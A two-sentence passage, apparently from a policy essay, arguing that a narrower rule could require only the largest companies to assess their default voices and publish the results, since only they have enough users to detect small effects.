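A narrower rule could require just the largest companies to assess their default voices and publish the results. Only they have enough users to detect a small effect, and they already know which voice each user hears.
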